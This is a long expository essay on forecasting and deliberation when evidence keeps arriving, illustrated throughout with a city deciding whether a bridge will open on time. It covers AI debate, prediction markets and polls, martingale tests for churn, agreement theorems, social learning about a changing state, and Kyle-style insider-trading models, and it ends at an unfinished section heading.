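# Reaching a judgment while the evidence keeps changing: debate, markets and polls with AI and human participants

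## What can change during a deliberation, and how to tell learning from churn

Debates, prediction markets and forecasting polls are protocols, meaning fixed procedures for turning what several people or AI systems know into a single judgment. Most of the theory behind these protocols assumes that the facts and the evidence do not change during the procedure. But many real deliberations run for weeks, and news reaches different participants at different times. Such asynchronous evidence is a problem for anyone who relies on the result, because a judgment that keeps changing may or may not be improving.

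Suppose a city asks in March whether its new bridge will open to traffic by 30 June. Inspection reports and suppliers' letters will keep arriving until then. An official who is not an engineer has to decide whether to hire ferries for the summer.

She could put the question to an AI debate. One AI system argues that the bridge will open in time, another argues that it will not, and after a set number of turns a human judge gives a verdict or a probability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes debate as one of the primary approaches to scalable oversight, the search for ways to let people judge AI work they could not fully check alone. Debate is meant to let the official tell which argument holds up against the other side's objections, even if she could have produced neither argument herself. Researchers imitate her position in experiments by pairing a weaker judge with stronger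 experts. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, the experts in a debate hold fixed, opposing positions for up to five turns.

She could also look to a prediction market, where traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the bridge opens by the date and nothing otherwise. A trader who puts the chance at 70% expects to gain by buying at 60 cents, and such purchases push the price up, so people read a price of 60 cents as a probability of 60%. The official can get this number at any hour without knowing who holds the relevant facts. The number is only approximate, partly because some traders buy contracts to offset a loss elsewhere, as *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) points out. A small trade can also move the price a long way when few orders are waiting.

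In a prediction poll, human or AI forecasters state probabilities, which they may revise, instead of trading. A formula, perhaps a plain average, combines the probabilities. The official can see each forecaster's figures and give more weight to forecasters with good records.

### Four kinds of change

In the simplest case, new evidence arrives about a fixed target, such as whether the bridge will open by 30 June. In March, much of what will decide this has yet to happen, but the question has only one answer, and every inspection report or dry week is evidence about it. Estimates of a fixed target should eventually settle, which is what convergence means.

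Suppose the official now asks how many weeks of work remain as of today. That number falls when the crew works and jumps when a weld fails, so an estimate that settled on one value would soon be wrong. Keeping an estimate close to a moving target like this is called tracking.

The rule that decides the answer can also change. If the contractor opens a single lane to buses on 20 June, somebody has to decide whether the bridge counts as open. That decision may move the forecast from 0.3 to 0.9 even though nobody has learned anything new about the construction. In a market, the decision is part of the resolution, the official ruling on how the question came out. The contract pays according to the resolution, so a trader can be certain about the state of the bridge and still be unsure what the contract is worth.

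Finally, a published forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If the market puts a June opening at 20%, the mayor may pay for a night shift, and the bridge opens in June. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this effect performativity in *Performative Prediction*. It happened in October 2025, when Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out a list of words, including "staking" and "Web3". Users of the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket had bet $84,000 on which words would be said on the call, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025).

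A public forecast f of this kind is correct only if R(f) = f, where R(f) is the probability of the event once f is public. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that at least one such f exists whenever R is continuous. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, a curve drawn from the left edge of a unit square to the right edge without lifting the pencil has to touch the diagonal, where R(f) = f.

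However, continuity can fail. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised epidemic in which policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many, so no single probability can be right. The paper proposes making two forecasts, one for each policy. In the example, both can be right, with many cases predicted without distancing and few with it. For the bridge, that would mean giving one probability with a night shift and one without.

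Accuracy is also a weaker reason to favour a forecast when the forecast can affect the outcome. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can always find predictions that shape outcomes and still pass strict tests of validity, but adds that such predictions are not always desirable. For example, a gloomy forecast may come true because it demoralises the crew. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, lists as an open problem what to reward when reporting a probability changes that probability.

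### Why a rational forecast is a martingale

When the target is fixed and the forecast has no influence on it, the expected value of tomorrow's forecast has to equal today's forecast. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If the official expected, on everything known today, that tomorrow's forecast would be higher on average, then today's forecast would be too low and she should raise it at once. Formally, today's forecast is the expected value of the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) given today's information, and tomorrow's is the same expectation given tomorrow's information. Averaging tomorrow's forecast over the information that might arrive by then gives back today's.

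The property requires the expected change in the forecast to be zero, but a rise can still be more likely than a fall. Say the forecast stands at 0.6 and an inspection is due tomorrow. The bridge passes with probability 0.8, which would raise the forecast to 0.7, and fails with probability 0.2, which would lower it to 0.2. The average is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, the same as the current forecast. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) informally describes the property as the unpredictability of the direction of updates. Taken literally, that is slightly too strong, since a rise is more likely than a fall in this example.

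### How much movement is justified

The martingale property also limits how much a forecast should move in total. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. They prove that for a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever process generates the news.

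The proof needs only school algebra. Let p be today's forecast and q tomorrow's. Multiplying out gives

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The left side is one day's movement minus that day's fall in uncertainty. On the right, 2p − 1 is known today, and p − q has an expected value of zero because the forecast is a martingale. Expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty for each day and, adding up the days, for any period. If the question ends with a definite answer, final uncertainty is zero, so expected total movement equals p(1 − p) at the starting forecast.

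Imagine that the forecast for the bridge runs 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8 and then 1, when the bridge opens.

| Step | Squared change | Fall in p(1 − p) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.4 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| Total | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Movement totals 0.33, while uncertainty falls by 0.25. The extra movement comes from the two middle steps, in which the forecast falls from 0.7 to below 0.5 and then rises again.

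The surplus does not prove that the forecaster made a mistake, because the identity concerns expected values. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in the working paper of the same title, give the example of someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and forecasts the chance that both land heads. She starts at 0.25. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0, and her movement is 1/16. If it is heads, she goes to 0.5 and then to 0 or 1, and her movement is 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the formula's figure of 0.25 × 0.75. No single path has that value, and a faultless forecaster exceeds it half the time.

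A single forecast path is evidence of churn only if it moves a great deal. For a forecast that starts at 0.5 and runs until the answer is known, Augenblick and Rabin prove that rational updating produces a total movement above about 2.07 at most one time in twenty. The bridge's 0.33 is far below that. Too little movement in a single path is never proof of irrational updating, because a rational forecast can rise in tiny steps through a long run of uneventful days and end at 1 with almost no total movement.

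Over many questions luck averages out, so if movement still exceeds the fall in uncertainty, the surplus points to churn, meaning that estimates move more than the new information justifies. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%. Errors in recording the forecasts also inflate movement, but to explain the whole surplus, the typical error would have to be about 13 percentage points for forecasts near 50%, which is hard to believe. For sports prices on the betting exchange Betfair, the surplus was under 5% after the economists removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise. Those prices still overreacted early in the events and underreacted later, but the two errors largely offset each other in the total. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*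 (2026) also reports underreaction in live prices on Kalshi.

When one judges a market by eye, the time left also matters, because large price swings near the deadline may be normal. Xi, Moallemi and colleagues (2026), in *Volatility in Prediction Markets*, treat p(1 − p) as the total variance of the price changes still to come before the deadline. With τ hours left, the basic term of their model assigns a variance of p(1 − p)/τ to the next hour. For a contract at 50 cents, this means a typical hourly change of 5 cents when 100 hours remain and 25 cents when four remain. Their data on Kalshi contracts show the same pattern, with the largest swings near even odds and close to resolution.

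Beliefs can also move too little, when a forecaster grows confident without having revised the forecast much. Language models have shown errors in both directions. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, had five frontier models choose experiments in batches and estimated the models' beliefs from their written reasoning. The beliefs moved too much, especially after the first batch of data, and this held after a correction for measurement noise. A study by He and colleagues found the opposite when models reasoned step by step without new outside evidence. In 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, beliefs tended to drift further toward the side they already favoured. Noise cannot easily explain that result, because it makes beliefs appear to move too much. The two studies more likely differ because new data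 kept arriving in the first, while the models in the second had only their own arguments to go on.

### Movement and accuracy

A forecast can pass the movement test and still be useless. Someone who says 0.5 every day until the bridge opens or the deadline passes, and only then says 1 or 0, satisfies the identity exactly but has told the official nothing. Accuracy has to be measured separately, usually with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. A constant 0.5 always scores 0.25. On the path above, where the bridge opens in the end, the forecasts score 0.25, 0.09, 0.36, 0.04 and 0. The retreat to 0.4 therefore worsened the score, whether or not it was reasonable at the time.

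Augenblick and Rabin's measure of uncertainty is the Brier score that a rational forecaster expects to receive. A forecaster who gives an event probability p, and is right about the odds, expects a score of p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to their measure, p(1 − p). Their identity implies that, on average, each unit of movement should come with one unit of improvement in the expected score, and churn is movement without a matching improvement.

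Churn can pass other checks, such as calibration. Augenblick and Rabin describe a person who forgets all earlier evidence and forecasts from the latest signal alone. Her forecasts are well calibrated, in that events she puts at 80% happen 80% of the time, but they swing back and forth indefinitely and never approach an answer. The movement test detects this problem, but it misses a forecaster who updates correctly from wrong assumptions about how bridges get built. The official needs the Brier score to detect that error.

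### When the target itself moves

None of this applies when the true answer changes over time. Suppose the question each morning is whether the site's crane is working today, and the crane switches between working and broken with probability 0.1 a day. An observer with a camera on the site reports 1 or 0 every morning and is always right. Over 100 days she expects ten switches, each adding 1 to her total movement, while p(1 − p) is zero at every report. Under the identity, her reports would count as extreme churn, although her Brier score is 0, the best possible.

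The proof fails at the martingale step because today's and tomorrow's reports are no longer expectations of the same thing. Each is about whether the crane works on the day of the report. An observer without a camera who is 90% sure that the crane works today should expect tomorrow's report to average 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but that is no reason for her to lower today's figure.

When the answer keeps changing, a group's error should settle down, rather than its estimate, since an estimate that converged would stop following the crane. *Social Learning in a Changing World* (2011) judges a group by how far its estimates are from the current state once the process has reached a steady state. *Adaptive Social Learning* (2020) finds that methods built for a fixed truth do poorly when the truth drifts, and examines a trade-off between adapting quickly after a change and being accurate between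 changes. These methods do poorly partly because some evidence goes out of date. A soil survey from January still bears on whether the bridge opens by June, but a January photograph of the crane is almost useless in March, and a group that keeps averaging it in will lag behind.

The official can often avoid the difficulty by putting a date in the question. "How many weeks of work will remain on 1 May?" has a single answer, so rational forecasts of it are a martingale again. The identity also holds, with the variance of the unknown number in place of p(1 − p). To use it, forecasters have to report how uncertain they are as well as their best guess.

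## Panels whose members exchange estimates while new observations arrive

The official could also put her question to a panel. Each member knows something different about the bridge, states a probability that it will open by 30 June, hears the other members' probabilities and revises. Theorists have shown that when the target is fixed, as it is here, members who reason perfectly will end up agreeing, even if news reaches them at different times. But they may agree without having used all their evidence, and much of the theory fails when the target changes over time.

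### Why members come to agree

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two current probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The theorem holds even if the two people have seen different evidence.

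The proof uses averaging. Suppose it is common knowledge that an engineer on the panel puts the chance at 0.7. Then every observation she could have made, consistent with what is common knowledge, would have led her to 0.7, so the average over those observations is also 0.7. Someone who knew only what is common knowledge would hold that average as their probability. If an accountant's figure is common knowledge too, it must equal the same average, 0.7.

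In Aumann's illustration, two people know nothing about a coin's bias, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, both move to 1/2 because each works out from the other's figure what the other saw, not because they average the two figures.

Two people can know each other's figures and still disagree, if the figures are not common knowledge. Aumann shows this with four equally likely states, which translate to the bridge as follows. In scenarios A and D the bridge opens on time, and in B and C it does not. The engineer can tell only whether the truth lies in the pair A and B or in the pair C and D. The accountant can tell only whether it is D. If the truth is A, the engineer's probability is 1/2 and the accountant's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's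 figure before either has spoken, yet the figures differ. If the two announce their figures in turn, they do reach agreement:

| Announcement | What the listener can infer |
|---|---|
| Engineer: 1/2 | Nothing, since she would say 1/2 in every scenario |
| Accountant: 1/3 | Not D, since he would then have said 1 |
| Engineer: 1/2 | Not C, since she would now have said 0 |
| Accountant: 1/2 | The two agree |

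The engineer's second announcement repeats her first, but this time it rules out scenario C, because in that scenario the accountant's figure would have changed her mind.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that this kind of exchange always ends in agreement after finitely many steps if each person can distinguish only finitely many cases. Roughly, as long as the two disagree, some announcement will eventually eliminate a possibility, and the number of possibilities is finite. They also showed that, for any number n, there is an example in which both people repeat the same conflicting figures for n − 1 steps and then agree at step n. A panel that looks deadlocked may therefore still be learning, at least if its members reason perfectly.

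### Agreement can leave evidence unused

Two people may also agree too soon. An online review of the paper, also called *We Can't Disagree Forever*, gives the example of two people who each roll a fair die in private and ask whether they rolled the same number. Whatever they roll, each puts the chance at 1/6 and knows that the other does too. Exchanging probabilities would never change their estimates, although a single sentence ("I rolled a six") would settle the question.

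Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense. If the dice are slightly biased, each possible roll leads to a slightly different probability, say 16.4% or 16.5%, so others can work out the roll from the stated probability. This depends on people stating and noticing such small differences. If panel members round to the nearest 5%, all these figures become 15%, and others can no longer work out the roll.

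*From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2013) shows that if a question has two possible answers and the members' signals are independent draws from one distribution given the true answer, then any probability the members come to agree on is the one they would have reached by pooling all their evidence. The order in which they talked makes no difference. The dice violate the independence condition, because if the two numbers match, one roll determines the other. Mossel and colleagues also find that agreement on a verdict without probabilities is generally not enough to guarantee the pooled answer, since the opinions of a small group can dominate everyone else's. The official should therefore ask her panel for probabilities rather than votes.

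### Messages and observations that keep arriving

So far, each person has had all her evidence from the start. In *Asymptotic agreement in distributed estimation* (Borkar and Varaiya, 1982), members instead update their estimates whenever they make a new observation or receive someone else's estimate, and they send their own estimates to randomly chosen colleagues. Their estimates still approach a common value if messages keep flowing from every member to every other, directly or through others.

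Tsitsiklis and Athans (1984), in *Convergence and Asymptotic Agreement in Distributed Decision Problems*, extended the result from estimates to decisions. Their proof is easiest to follow when members remember everything. Each member then only gains information about the fixed target, so her forecast is a martingale, and her initial uncertainty about the target limits the forecast's expected total movement. Her revisions must therefore shrink toward zero as the panel continues.

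To see why members settle on the same value, compare their accuracy. If the engineer keeps hearing from the accountant, her estimate must in the long run be at least as accurate as his, because she could always copy it. He keeps hearing from her too, perhaps through others, so in the long run their expected errors are equal. Now suppose that their estimates x and y still differed. For any true value θ,

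((x + y)/2 − θ)² = ½(x − θ)² + ½(y − θ)² − ¼(x − y)².

The average of the two estimates would then have a smaller expected error than either. But the engineer knows both x and y, so if she reasons perfectly, her own estimate is already expected to be at least as accurate as the average. The gap between x and y must therefore shrink to zero.

The argument needs strong assumptions. All members share the same prior and the same model of how evidence arises, and they want to minimise the same error. Every message arrives, though perhaps after a random delay, and the recipient knows who sent it. The most demanding assumption is that members can interpret the estimates they receive, which may require knowing who has told what to whom. Tsitsiklis and Athans point out that this difficulty disappears if every member broadcasts each estimate to the whole panel. They leave open what happens when members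 have different models of the world.

Other assumptions matter less. Tsitsiklis and Athans show that estimates still converge when random noise distorts the messages. Under stricter rules about message timing, disagreements still shrink to zero even if members remember only their own last estimate and the latest message. Instead of messaging each other directly, members can also send their estimates to a coordinator who knows nothing about the subject and sends back a weighted average, much as a prediction poll might publish its running average.

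The value that members agree on is not necessarily the best one. Borkar and Varaiya found that it can depend on the order in which members send their estimates, so two panels with identical evidence may agree on different answers. If the unknown quantity and all observations follow a joint normal distribution, members reach the answer they would get by pooling all their observations, as long as each remembers her own. Tsitsiklis and Athans simulated this case by dividing 18 noisy measurements of one number among two or six members. The estimates approached the pooled answer much faster with two members than with six, and faster when the measurement errors were less correlated.

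A guarantee of eventual agreement is also weak when the question has a deadline, because everyone on the panel will agree on 1 July, when they can see whether the bridge is open. The official needs to know how good the estimates are in April, and the convergence theorems don't establish this in general. Tsitsiklis and Athans propose ending the exchange once all members' estimates are within a small distance of each other and nobody's latest revision exceeds that distance. They prove that this happens in finite time. But the rule would stop the two dice players immediately, while the decisive evidence is still private.

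Real members reason imperfectly, but they may still reach the right answer if the target is fixed. Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules*, study members who remember only their neighbours' latest beliefs, combine them by some rule of thumb and then update on their own new signal. The rules may differ between members and change over time. Under certain conditions, everyone still learns the truth, because new signals about the same fact keep arriving and eventually outweigh the mistakes. However, a single member who receives no information can badly slow the whole group's learning.

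### When the state can change

Take the crane again, with its 0.1 chance of switching each day. If a panel believes with probability p that the crane works today, its probability for tomorrow is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

Even if the panel is certain today (p = 1), this comes to 0.9. More observations from earlier days cannot raise it, because they can at best establish where the crane stands today. Without new observations, the probability keeps falling toward one half, to 0.82 after two days, 0.76 after three and about 0.55 after ten.

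This cap also determines how fast the panel should change its mind. If reports are independent and each is right 80% of the time, one report multiplies the odds by four in the direction it points. If the crane could never change, ten favourable reports would take the odds from even to about a million to one, and cancelling them would take ten unfavourable ones. Because the real crane can change, the odds at the start of a day are never better than nine to one. One unfavourable report that day lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.69, and a second lowers it to 0.36. A panel that assumed the crane could not change would dismiss both reports as flukes.

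Members who learn from each other have a further problem, because a colleague's estimate mixes new information with old. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2019), in *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment*, model a quantity that drifts a little every period. Each member sees a noisy private signal of its current value and some neighbours' past estimates, and makes the best estimate she can. In this model, groups can learn very well if members have neighbours whose signals differ in quality.

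Dasaratha and colleagues explain the reason with a simpler example about media outlets that share a source, which also applies to the bridge. Suppose that ten weeks of work remain, but everyone has read a progress report that gives 14. Many inspectors combine the report with their own measurements, whose errors average out. Half of them have good instruments and put a weight of 0.75 on their own measurements, so their estimates average 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 14 = 11 weeks. The other half have poor instruments, use a weight of 0.25, and average 13. The official sees only these two averages, but she knows the weights. The well-equipped group puts 0.5 less weight on the report, and its average is two weeks lower. Removing the remaining 0.25 should lower the estimate by one more week, to the true figure of ten.

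If the city now buys good instruments for everyone, the inspectors' estimates average 11. With no second group for comparison, the official cannot tell how far the report has misled the inspectors, and her estimate is wrong by a week. It is worse than before, even though every inspector has become more accurate. In the drifting model, out-of-date information misleads members as the report misleads the inspectors. Members with precise signals rely less on the past, so comparing them with the others helps to separate recent changes from out-of-date information.

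The official has to be quite sophisticated to benefit. Her calculation, 1.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 13, puts a negative weight on one group of inspectors. If she had simply averaged the two groups, she would have said 12, and the new instruments would have helped her. Dasaratha and colleagues show that rules of thumb that ignore how neighbours' estimates overlap almost always fall short in a changing world. In a later version, *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State*, they add that a group without differing signals, or without this sophistication, can do far worse than the ideal even in networks that would learn a fixed state efficiently. The effect does not require enormous groups, since it also appeared when they computed outcomes for real social networks of several hundred people with 10 to 20 neighbours each.

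Incentives can also make a consensus less reliable. Lévy, Pęski and Vieille (2022), in *Stationary social learning in a changing environment*, study a state that flips at random. In each period new people arrive, look at a few earlier choices, decide whether to pay for a signal of their own, and then guess the current state. If everyone copied the consensus, nobody would notice the next flip, and the consensus would soon be worthless. Some people must therefore keep buying signals, but they will do so only if the consensus is wrong often enough to make it worthwhile.

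Any chance that the state will change, however small, limits what people can learn from each other. If the state never changes, a result by Banerjee and Fudenberg implies that a population whose members each see two past choices eventually learns the truth. Lévy and colleagues find that when the state can change, seeing two choices is no better than seeing one, and may be worse. The main exception is a population whose members get free signals that are occasionally strong enough to overturn any belief.

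Groups in this model also respond late. When flips are rare, nearly everyone makes the same choice at any one time, and they keep making it for a while after the state has flipped. Then a few people switch, others copy them, and the whole group changes its choice very quickly. An outsider might wrongly conclude that the state flipped only when the group switched.

More precise signals can lengthen the delay because everyone who checks gets the same answer. Past choices become nearly unanimous, so newcomers rarely see a dissenting choice that would make them doubt the consensus. Suppose, in the extreme case, that a correct guess is worth 1 and a perfect check costs 0.2. People who couldn't see others' choices would check every time and earn 0.8. Lévy and colleagues show that when flips are rare, people who can see others' choices also earn just 0.8 on average. A planner who could decide who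 checks would do almost perfectly by having only a tiny share of people check. This is a reason for the official to pay one or two panel members to visit the site every morning, however confident the others are.

### New evidence or an echo

When a panel member raises her probability, the others cannot tell from the new figure whether she has seen new evidence or only listened to her colleagues. Even a first estimate does not show how much evidence it is based on. In Aumann's coin example, a person who has seen one toss, a head, puts the probability of heads at 2/3, and so does a person who has seen three heads and a tail. If another panel member has seen a single tail and says 1/3, pooling the evidence gives 1/2 in the first case and 4/7 in the second.

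Shared evidence causes a larger error. The online review describes a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Two people each see one toss land heads, and each estimates a 90% chance that the coin favours heads. If they saw different tosses, their pooled estimate should be about 99%, but if they saw the same toss, it should still be 90%. Perfect reasoners who think these two cases are equally likely would settle on 94%, the best they can do without asking each other what they saw.

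In a panel that runs for weeks, a member can count her own evidence twice when it comes back to her through someone else's estimate. Suppose the engineer reads an inspection report on Monday and goes from 0.5 to 0.8. The accountant hears this and also moves to 0.8. On Wednesday the engineer notices his rise, takes it for independent evidence as strong as her own, and goes to 0.94. No new evidence has arrived since Monday, so nothing justifies her second revision. The same can happen when language models exchange answers. The theorems exclude such double counting by assuming that members know how every message came about.

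In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) propose asking experts for reasons along with probabilities. They model each expert's information as a sum of small pieces, some of which other experts also hold. A probability reveals only the total, so experts also give reasons that identify the pieces. The next expert can then ignore the pieces already shared and add only what is new.

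Their model shows how much giving reasons can add. Let ρ be the share of information that any two experts have in common. Without reasons, the expected evidence from t experts, measured in log odds, equals that from t/(1 + (t − 1)ρ) independent experts. With ρ = 0.5, two experts are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, and the limit for a large panel is 2. With reasons, two experts are equivalent to 1.5, and the limit depends on how quickly later experts run out of new information. At the fastest rate the model allows, the limit is still 2, though the panel approaches it sooner. At a tenth of that rate, the limit rises to about 8.5.

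Experts need an incentive to give reasons, because doing so takes effort. In Srinivasan and colleagues' scheme, experts report one after another to a supervisor, and each sees all earlier reports. Once the outcome is known, each expert receives a payment based on how much her report improved the supervisor's forecast. These payments alone don't motivate experts to give reasons, because a supervisor who trusts them would adopt a probability just as readily without one. The supervisor therefore commits in advance to ignoring any report without a reason. If the payments cover the effort, it is an equilibrium for all experts to report honest probabilities and reasons.

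The commitment has to be credible, which is hard because a supervisor who wants to be accurate will be tempted to use a good forecast that comes without a reason. Experts also have little incentive to give honest reasons, since they lose nothing by giving a false reason that supports the same probability. As a remedy, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also giving experts a share of the reward for the supervisor's later accuracy. They assume that the experts share a prior and update perfectly, that every pair of experts overlaps equally, and that the supervisor can understand the reasons.

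They also assume a fixed outcome. If the outcome can change, panel members need to give the dates of their observations along with their reasons. Suppose one member puts the chance that a crane is working today at 0.9 and another puts it at 0.18. Averaging the two gives 0.54. But if the first member saw the crane working yesterday and the second saw it broken two days ago, both have reasoned correctly, and the right answer is 0.9 because the newer sighting makes the older one irrelevant.

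## A market with one trader who keeps learning

A trader may lose his profit by stating what he knows, while panel members lose nothing. If an accountant who had seen the bridge's final bill announced the figure, the price would jump to it and he could no longer buy cheaply. Others can learn what he knows only from his trades, and he decides when to make them.

Economists have worked out how quickly the price comes to reflect what such a trader knows. They assume rational expectations, which means that traders and price-setters draw correct inferences from the prices and orders they see. The accountant knows how his orders will move the price, and whoever sets the price knows how an accountant with inside information would trade. The speed then depends largely on whether he keeps learning and whether he knows when the market will end.

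### Kyle's model

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) describes a market with three kinds of participant. An insider knows what the asset will pay. Noise traders place random orders unrelated to the payoff. Market makers set the price and take the other side of everyone's orders.

Suppose a contract pays $1 for every million dollars of the bridge's final cost, which the city will publish on a known day. The market maker expects a payoff of $200, with a variance of 100, so a typical error is $10. The accountant knows the payoff will be $210.

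The simplest version has a single auction. The accountant and the noise traders place their orders at the same time. The market maker sees only the total, sets the price equal to the expected payoff given that total, and fills all the orders at that price. The price is 200 + λ × (total order), so each extra contract ordered raises it by λ dollars.

If the accountant buys x contracts, his expected profit is (210 − 200 − λx)x, which is largest when x = 10/(2λ). This is half the amount that would push the price to $210. If the noise traders' total order has a standard deviation of 100 contracts, Kyle's solution gives λ = 10/(2 × 100) = 0.05. The accountant therefore buys 100 contracts, expects to pay $205 each and expects to earn $500. If he bought 200, he would expect to pay $210 each and earn nothing.

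The market maker can work out that the accountant buys ten contracts for each dollar by which the payoff exceeds $200. So before the auction, the accountant's order is as variable as the noise traders', and on average half of any total comes from him. If the total is 60 contracts, the market maker attributes 30 to the accountant and infers a payoff of $203. The pricing rule gives the same figure, so each side's assumption about the other is correct. The auction halves the market maker's variance for the payoff, to 50.

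In this model, adding noise leaves the price just as informative. If the noise traders double their orders, they hide the accountant's trades better, so he doubles his own. He earns twice as much, and the remaining variance is still 50.

With many auctions before the publication date, the accountant can spread out his purchases. Kyle shows that as the time between auctions shrinks to zero, λ must be the same throughout. If orders moved the price less later, the accountant could drive the price up now and then sell at a higher average price than he paid, on any scale. If they moved it more later, he would use all his information immediately. Later orders would then contain no information, and the market maker would have no reason to change the price in response to them.

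With a constant λ, the price moves by about the same amount each day. Since the price is also a martingale, its expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so uncertainty falls by the same amount each day too. If trading runs from t = 0 to t = 1 and the starting variance is Σ₀, the remaining variance is

Σ(t) = (1 − t)Σ₀.

A variance that starts at 100 therefore falls to 50 halfway through the period, to 10 after nine tenths of it, and to zero at publication. An official who has to set a budget halfway through sees a price that is typically off by $7.10, even though the accountant has known the exact figure since the first day.

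### The rush before a known deadline

In the continuous version, the accountant buys at a rate proportional to the gap between the payoff and the price. The rate per dollar of gap is proportional to 1/(1 − t), so it grows without limit as the deadline approaches.

| Share of period elapsed | Remaining variance | Typical gap | Buying rate per dollar of gap (start = 1) | Typical buying rate (start = 1) |
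|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $10.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50 | $7.10 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | $3.20 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | $1.00 | 100 | 10 |

Early on, the accountant has no reason to hurry, because he knows when the city will publish the figure and expects later orders to move the price just as much as early ones. But any gap that remains at publication is profit he has missed, so he has to close it before then.

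The official would not see this rush in a price chart, because it does not make the price more volatile. Noise trading still accounts for almost all of the price's movement over short intervals. The accountant's trades matter because they keep pushing the price in the same direction, while the noise trades tend to cancel out.

### A moving value and a random announcement

Caldentey and Stacchetti (2010), in *Insider Trading With a Random Deadline*, change three of Kyle's assumptions. The value now follows a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk with no tendency to rise or fall, and the insider keeps observing it. The announcement comes at a random time, and the chance that it comes in the next moment stays the same however long the market has run. An earlier version, *Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation* (2007), gives the full derivation.

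In the bridge example, traders could buy and sell a contract on the total value of the contractors' outstanding claims for extra payment. The total changes as the contractors file and drop claims, and the accountant sees every change. Auditors may publish the total at any time, and the contract then pays $1 for every million dollars outstanding that day.

Let the starting variance again be 100, and let the value's random movement add σ² = 10 each week. The announcement arrives at a rate of μ = 0.1 per week, which makes the average wait ten weeks. (Discounting of future profits would have much the same effect as a higher μ, and is left out here.)

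If the announcement has not come by then, the price catches up with the value at a time T, which satisfies

Σ₀ + σ²T = σ²(e^(2μT) − 1)/(2μ).

The left side is all the private information the accountant has received by time T, measured as variance, and the right side is all the information his orders have revealed. With these numbers, T is about 7.5 weeks, and there is a 47% chance the market lasts that long.

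Before T, the price's response to orders, λ, falls at rate μ. If the accountant waits, he risks an announcement that would end his advantage, but he can expect to trade on better terms if none comes. Caldentey and Stacchetti show that these effects cancel, so he is willing to release his information gradually.

By time T, λ has fallen so far that the market maker learns from orders only as fast as new information arrives. If λ fell any further, the market maker's uncertainty would start to grow. λ therefore stays constant from then on, and the accountant still takes a risk by waiting but gains nothing from it. He trades immediately on every change in the claims. He also offsets the noise traders' orders with opposite trades, so the price follows the value almost exactly.

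The accountant reveals his information sooner because the value keeps changing. If the value stayed fixed after the first day and the announcement were still random, T would be infinite and the variance would fall as Σ₀e^(−2μt), never reaching zero. The variance in the table is the variance of the market maker's error about the current value.

| Weeks without an announcement | Variance, fixed value | Variance, moving value |
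|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 61 | 36 |
| 5 | 37 | 8 |
| 7.5 | 22 | 0 |

When the value keeps moving, the accountant can expect a continuing income from new information. He wants to start collecting it soon because an announcement could end it at any time. Greater volatility strengthens this motive, so T falls to about 4.3 weeks if the value's movement adds 40 a week to the variance instead of 10.

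Even a price that follows the current total exactly is an uncertain forecast of the eventual payoff, because the claims will keep changing until the auditors publish. After T, the variance of the payoff stays at σ²/μ = 100 until an announcement comes. Someone who looked only at the weeks without an announcement would see the price move while this uncertainty stayed the same, and might mistake tracking for churn. But each week there is about a 9.5% chance that an announcement removes all 100 units of variance, so the expected fall in variance is about 9.5, which equals the expected movement over the same week.

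### How the insider profits from an accurate price

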